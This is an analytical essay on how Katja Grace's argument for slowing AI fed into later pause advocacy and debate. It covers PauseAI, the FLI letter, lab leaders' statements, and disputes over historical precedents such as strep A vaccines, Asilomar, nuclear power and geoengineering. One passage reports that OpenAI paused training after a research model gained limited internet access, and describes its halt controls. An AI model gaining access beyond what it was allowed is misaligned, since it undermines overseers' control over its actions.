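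Meindertsma's arguments also differ from Grace's. Spencer Greenberg, host of Clearer Thinking, asked him what made AI special, given that society had mostly not needed to pause other technologies. He argued that intelligence is unusually powerful because it can lead to so many other inventions. He did not dispute the question's premise, as someone with Grace's essay in mind might have done by listing technologies that people had held back.

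When Greenberg raised the problem of reckless rivals, Meindertsma argued that governments could track the hardware and keep it from anyone who broke the rules, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes virtually all the advanced chips and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Grace had mainly argued that rivals had less reason to race than people thought.

PauseAI wants frontier development to stop until people can prove it safe, which is closer to Grace's idea of halting whole categories of work than to FLI's six-month pause. But others had proposed this before her. Otto Barten was apparently the commenter under her essay who had been arguing since 2020 for proof of safety first. He directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform public debate about such dangers. Barten later wrote an article with Meindertsma, and he now sits on PauseAI's board.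 If he was the commenter, the essay reached someone close to PauseAI, but he had already held the view for about two years.

It is harder to tell whether Holly Elmore, who leads a separate organisation called PauseAI US, knew of the essay. She used to work on wild animal welfare at a think tank. That interest is common in effective altruism, so she may well have seen the essay on the EA Forum. Neither PauseAI's account of its own history nor Goldman's article, for which Elmore gave an interview, mentions Grace.

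Grace suspected that people hear "slow down AI" and picture sabotage or terrorism, when she meant ordinary activities such as persuading funders and writing opinion pieces. PauseAI has had to fight that association. In April 2026 a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's Discord server, according to Goldman, although PauseAI said that none explicitly called for violence and that he was never a member. Elmore had earlier expelled the two founders of another group, Stop AI, because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience.

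### Two of Grace's guesses, tested in 2026

In the essay, Grace guessed that it would take only about ten people to get "a decent slow-down". Convincing the most relevant leaders of AI labs that the danger was very serious and worth prioritising might be enough. She admitted that she had little evidence for this.

The statement of May 2023 was an early and partial test. The heads of three leading labs had publicly named extinction from AI as a risk alongside nuclear war, but by that September, as Albergotti observed, companies and consumers had only adopted AI faster. By September 2026 lab leaders had gone further and publicly supported slowing development. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' statements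 amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

No general slowdown had followed by early December. Grace's guess seems to leave out a step, because leaders can believe in the danger and still fear that their rivals will carry on, or that a court will punish them for stopping together. This doesn't refute her, since public statements are poor evidence of what leaders privately believe, and the leaders of four companies may not be enough.

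OpenAI did stop some of its work that year, for more immediate reasons. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). OpenAI described a broader pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

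Grace also guessed that one pause makes the next easier. She had told Hear This Idea that an early pause would put systems in place and show people that stopping was possible. OpenAI's pauses fit this guess, since the second came about a month after the first and seems to have covered more. But the company may simply have run into another problem.

The part about systems holds up better. OpenAI now has a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It could presumably stop faster next time, but that is little evidence that it would stop for longer. The autumn pause lasted eleven days and applied to one company, whereas FLI had asked every lab to stop for at least six months. Competing labs have yet to pause together, and nothing connects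 either pause, or the leaders' statements, to Grace's essay.

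## How were her examples of forgone technologies reused and disputed?

Grace's case against technological inevitability relies on examples of apparently valuable technologies that people gave up or slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. She lists medical research, nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, gene drives (which spread a gene through a wild population), weapons of mass destruction, human cloning and genetic engineering, recreational drugs, and geoengineering (here, deliberately cooling the planet). She also includes much of the science of human beings, and guessed that data protection and ethics rules had taken up more than half the effort of a survey she had recently run.

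Grace uses the list to support the modest claim that economic value alone does not make a technology inevitable. In a note she quotes Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability unless scientific and technological effort more or less stops. A fifty-year delay would be compatible with that conjecture.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued for a stronger kind of inevitability in his book *The Coming Wave*. He claimed that technologies as broadly useful as AI spread by default, and that past societies that resisted them all gave in. Charlie Harrison, who studied protest movements in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, replied with Suleyman's own examples. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, and Japan's rulers shut out the world for almost 300 years. Harrison argued that even a much shorter delay might be vital for AI.

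### Strep A and Asilomar

Grace's first example is vaccines against the bacterium strep A. She says the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, despite 500,000 deaths a year worldwide. This is roughly right but simplified. Strep A usually causes sore throats, but it can also lead to rheumatic fever, in which the immune system attacks the heart. In the 1960s, researchers gave an experimental vaccine to 21 healthy siblings of rheumatic fever patients, and two or three developed the disease. In 1979 the FDA prohibited strep A material in a class of bacterial vaccines, and it dropped the rule in the mid-2000s.

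The rule restricted what a vaccine could contain but did not ban testing, and a small American trial began before the FDA dropped the rule. But few people had a reason to test a product they might be unable to sell, so Grace's description captures the practical effect fairly well. The death toll is a 2005 estimate for all severe strep A disease, and a vaccine would have prevented only some of those deaths. Nearly two decades after the rule ended, there was still no licensed vaccine. The bacterium has many strains, and many of its victims live in countries that can't pay much for vaccines. The case shows that a handful of alarming results can hold up research for decades, but the commercial incentive to develop this vaccine was probably never very strong.

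Her other historical example is recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a human gut bacterium, and colleagues feared that it might spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar the following February and replaced the moratorium with rules that required riskier work to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them.

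Grace accurately describes the restraint on recombinant DNA research as a moratorium followed by guidelines that prohibited some experiments. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) is less precise. It says that scientists halted recombinant DNA experiments in the 1960s and 1970s because of hazards, but the technique dates only from the early 1970s, and the moratorium covered only some uses of it.

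The 1974 moratorium also lasted about seven months, which makes it a good precedent for the six-month pause FLI wanted but a poor one for giving up a technology. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett, a critic of long pauses, distinguishes brief moratoriums from lasting ones. He counts the 1974 moratorium among those that were quickly lifted, along with the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research. Others became lasting bans, such as those on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests.

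### Where the examples turned up again

Grace's list linked to a page where her organisation, AI Impacts, might collect more cases. This became the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. This definition is narrower than Grace's and more useful for AI, because it covers cases where the people deciding don't believe in the danger or wouldn't suffer from it.

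Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, investigated three cases. The organization's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value forgone at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century for geoengineering and $1–10 billion a year for nuclear power. The third case is human challenge trials, which test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. For Covid alone, not using them led to an estimated loss of $1–10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives.

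The Future of Life Institute's footnote in the pause letter on technologies that society had paused reads in full: "Examples include human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research, and eugenics." The first two are also on Grace's list. Gain-of-function research is an odd choice, because the moratorium on it did not last and people sceptical of government action on AI use it as their standard example of failure.

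PauseAI uses different precedents. *The Feasibility of a Pause* mostly lists treaties, including the Montreal Protocol on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. It also notes that about 60 countries have fully or partly banned human cloning without a binding global treaty, and that nobody has verifiably cloned a person. PauseAI says on a flyer that humanity has banned or slowed human genetic modification, CFCs and geoengineering, citing Harrison's study.

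In October 2023 Heninger used his case studies in an essay arguing that a long halt to AI need not lead to dystopia. Grace repeated her own list in a 2026 LessWrong post answering people who say that nobody can prevent progress.

| Later use | Examples shared with Grace's list | Link to Grace's essay |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' project | Geoengineering, nuclear power, vaccine trials | Explicit: she linked to it from her list |
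| Future of Life Institute's footnote | Human cloning, human genetic modification | Overlap only |
| PauseAI's web page | Weapons, human cloning | Overlap only |
| PauseAI's flyer | Human genetic modification, geoengineering | Overlap; PauseAI cites Harrison |
| Heninger's 2023 essay | Nuclear power, geoengineering, weapons, cloning | Indirect: he worked on the project, and she thanks him in the essay |
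| Grace's 2026 post | The list itself | Explicit: she quotes it |

Some of the overlap probably has a common source. Grace credits part of her inspiration to a spreadsheet and an essay by Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, and to the language model GPT-3. Maas's survey of delayed and abandoned technologies includes about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more investigation. On Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, he asks whether societies could delay or give up powerful but risky technologies if protecting the long-term future required it. He also commented on a draft of Harrison's study. An example in PauseAI's flyer could therefore have come from Maas without passing through Grace.

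Others have reached the argument independently. Sharpe (2025) made a similar historical case in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* after taking a course on AI safety, and learned only during his final review that several earlier posts had made many of the same points. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the nuclear, biological weapons and ozone treaties and the UN declaration on human cloning. *Can a technology really be stopped?* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a book on extinction from AI, adds that every American state requires a licensing exam for styling hair.

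One writer on the EA Forum quoted Grace directly, alongside Maas. The writer's friend, who worked on technical AI safety, didn't believe that AI progress could stop, so the writer sent a list of reasons it could, including Grace's passage on forgone technologies.

### Did people hold back the right things?

One LessWrong reader found nuclear power a strange success story because countries had obstructed its productive use while doing comparatively little to hinder nuclear weapons. The reader argued that if AI went the same way, the world would get military systems capable of causing extinction and miss many of the benefits.

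Some of the opposition to nuclear power was about weapons. AI Impacts' *Nuclear power* notes that the association with bombs makes reactors seem more dangerous than they are, and that countries can use the same technology to make weapons. This explains why the wrong technology was held back, but it doesn't make the outcome any better. The objection doesn't refute Grace's claim that people can resist valuable technologies, though it weakens the hope that slowing everything near a dangerous technology will slow the dangerous part.

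She had also called nuclear non-proliferation impressive coordination. Critics replied that five states had the bomb before the non-proliferation treaty, that about four more acquired it afterwards, and that the treaty didn't stop the superpowers from building thousands of weapons. Heninger considers the evidence mixed. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them, and by his count only the United States and France developed them independently. The most powerful bomb ever exploded dates from 1961, and he thinks test bans probably helped prevent a more powerful explosion since.

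That is a real achievement, but AI may require a different kind. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts explained why in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), since retitled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Most past technologies carried risks that grew with the amount people built. For someone worried about nuclear waste, two power stations are about twice as bad as one. A single AI system, however, might endanger everyone, in which case doing as well as the world did with nuclear power would not be enough.

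Other readers thought the list weakened Grace's case because forgoing so many of the technologies looks like a mistake. One argued that several of these fields could be tremendously valuable with proper funding and safeguards, and that governments had banned the work without building any safeguards. Korzekwa partly agrees. He calls public support for the current nuclear safety regime gravely mistaken, and reports that safety oversight has made American reactors ten times as expensive to build.

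Grace can reply that she was showing what people are able to do, and she concedes that the caution was probably often excessive. This answers anyone who thinks restraint is impossible, but it leaves open whether restraint would be wise. The two questions are harder to separate than she suggests, because the same incentives may explain both the restraint and the excess. Korzekwa points out that regulators are blamed when they approve something harmful, get little credit for good approvals, and are rarely blamed for blocking something good. This helps them withstand pressure when billions of dollars are at stake, but it also gives them little reason to distinguish a reckless project from a useful one.

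Scientists planned a geoengineering trial flight in Sweden that would have released no particles, but called it off after environmental groups and the Saami Council objected. Korzekwa notes that opponents cite the lack of evidence on safety, but that the evidence is lacking because they have blocked the research. The taboo on the subject was also fragile. The number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years after the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006.

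### Is AI harder to resist?

The estimates of forgone value are large, but the companies that could have developed these technologies may not have captured much of it. Geoengineering might save the world trillions of dollars, but no company could keep much of that. It is also unclear whether Pfizer would have earned more by selling its Covid vaccine two months earlier. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that his organisation's cases show strong resistance to temptation. He expects companies to capture the gains from AI more easily than those from nuclear power or geoengineering.

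Germany's nuclear phase-out is a better test. Harrison reports that a 2010 law extending the lives of nuclear plants offered energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits. The government reversed course after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and Germany completed the phase-out in April 2023 even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices. So a government can give up a technology despite large, concentrated profits, at least when a frightening accident has just happened and voters are angry.

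Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who study the economics of AI, argued in 2023 that AI's gains may be far larger and quicker than those from technologies people have restrained. They gave the example of Britain, which failed to contain its industrial technology. It forbade skilled textile workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export their machines, but the know-how got out anyway and rivals industrialised.

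Heninger partly answers this in his essay, arguing that it is much easier to prevent innovation than to prevent the spread of something that already exists, because a copier knows that it works and can hire people who have built it. England was trying to stop others from copying machines it already used profitably. A halt to frontier AI development would aim to prevent the next systems from being built, though it would do little about those already in use.

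He also argued that policymakers in 2023 could not have known whether AI would deliver its promised gains, and that the promises sounded much like the hype around other technologies. This reply is weaker now that governments can see more of the results.

Commenters on Grace's 2026 post developed the most precise version of the disagreement. One accepted that people can stop or delay some technologies, but named three features that together set AI apart:

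- The danger has little political weight and no scientific consensus behind it, and nobody can yet point to a concrete instance that would convince an outsider.
- Any policy that stops superintelligence would probably have massive, concrete economic costs.
- Countries would have to coordinate globally, and fast.

No example on her list, the commenter said, has all three.

Another commenter replied that Grace's list has many precedents for the second and third features. The commenter added that losing a future benefit is different from damaging the existing economy, and that nobody is proposing to take away today's language models. The commenter treated the first feature as a self-fulfilling prophecy, since it amounts to saying that the arguments can't win because they haven't won yet.

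The reply is fair about persuasion, but it takes the features one at a time, and the objection was about their combination. CFCs, which Grace left off her list but AI Impacts included on its own list, probably come closest to that combination. The United States banned some uses in the late 1970s, when the science was still in dispute. Most countries acted after scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985, and they agreed to the Montreal Protocol two years later. The world moved fast, but only once the danger was visible, and people who fear AI mostly want it to act before that point.

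Fast coordination matters more for AI than for most of the other cases because one country holding back alone could increase the risk from AI elsewhere. Italy could ban nuclear power without making French reactors any more dangerous. Carl Shulman, replying to Sharpe, argued that if the United States slowed down alone, its lead over China would shrink, leaving both countries less time for safety when it mattered most. Another commenter suggested that China might slow down too, either because it felt less pressure to hurry or because it had been copying American models. Shulman thought copying would reduce the effect but that the gap would still close.

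### Would a long ban need a police state?

In 2023, Barnett and Nora Belrose, another critic of a pause, raised a different difficulty. If governments banned advanced AI, research might move to countries with weaker rules, and better algorithms might eventually let somebody build AGI on a personal computer. To keep the ban working, governments would need to watch almost everyone, everywhere. Belrose feared that a global government with such powers could become a permanent tyranny. Barnett said that supporters of a pause don't necessarily want a police state. He would consider one himself if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thought the arguments for catastrophe were too abstract to justify one.

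Heninger answers with a thought experiment in which somebody in 1978 is told that the United States will not start and finish another nuclear power station until 2023. He admits the dates are slightly unfair, because some plants already under construction opened in between. In 1973 the government had expected nuclear power to provide more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. The listener might guess that a war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian state had intervened. In fact, regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomical, nuclear power levelled off at about a fifth of electricity, and the rest of society carried on.

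He doubts that research would simply move abroad. Innovation tends to cluster in a few cities, and these clusters need capital, skilled people and the rule of law. If regulators crush a cluster, it usually doesn't reappear in another country. Algorithms would improve more slowly during a long ban as money and talent left the field. Like Meindertsma, he also points to the small number of firms behind the most advanced chips.

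This is a good answer for a pause of a few decades. Most of Heninger's cases cover about 50 years, and he says they are useful evidence about a 100-year pause but much less useful for a 1,000-year one. Barnett had already allowed that ordinary regulation might hold AI back for 50 years. Their factual disagreement is therefore mainly about the very long run, where neither has much evidence. Heninger suspects that even a police state would fail over that span unless each generation persuaded the next that it was worth keeping.

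One of his readers pointed out that he had listed technologies people stopped but left out those they tried and failed to stop, which tended to be cheap and easy to make in secret. This is a serious problem for using any of these lists to estimate the odds, because successes alone can prove that restraint is possible but give little evidence of how often it works. If training powerful AI becomes cheap, AI will look more like the missing cases. Another reader noted that a 50-year ban would outlast most of the people he loved.

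### Slowing without stopping

In her 2026 post, Grace relied less on technologies that people had abandoned altogether and more on drugs. She asked whether people who say that nobody can prevent progress think the FDA doesn't slow down the pharmaceutical industry. She suggested that drug development may not look slow because everyone is used to its pace, or that the delay may not seem to count because it is only a side effect of making drugs safe. If it is the latter, she wrote, slowing AI as a side effect of making it safe would be enough. If her opponents mean only that nobody can halt a technology completely, she wrote, slowing it a lot would generally be enough.

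The drug comparison avoids several of the earlier objections because it doesn't require a worldwide ban, a thousand years of enforcement or a technology that nobody wants. But the FDA's delays are useful largely because companies must use the time to test whether a drug is safe. One commenter on Grace's post was sure that the US government could slow AI developers with red tape, but had no confidence that it could do so without also slowing safety research.
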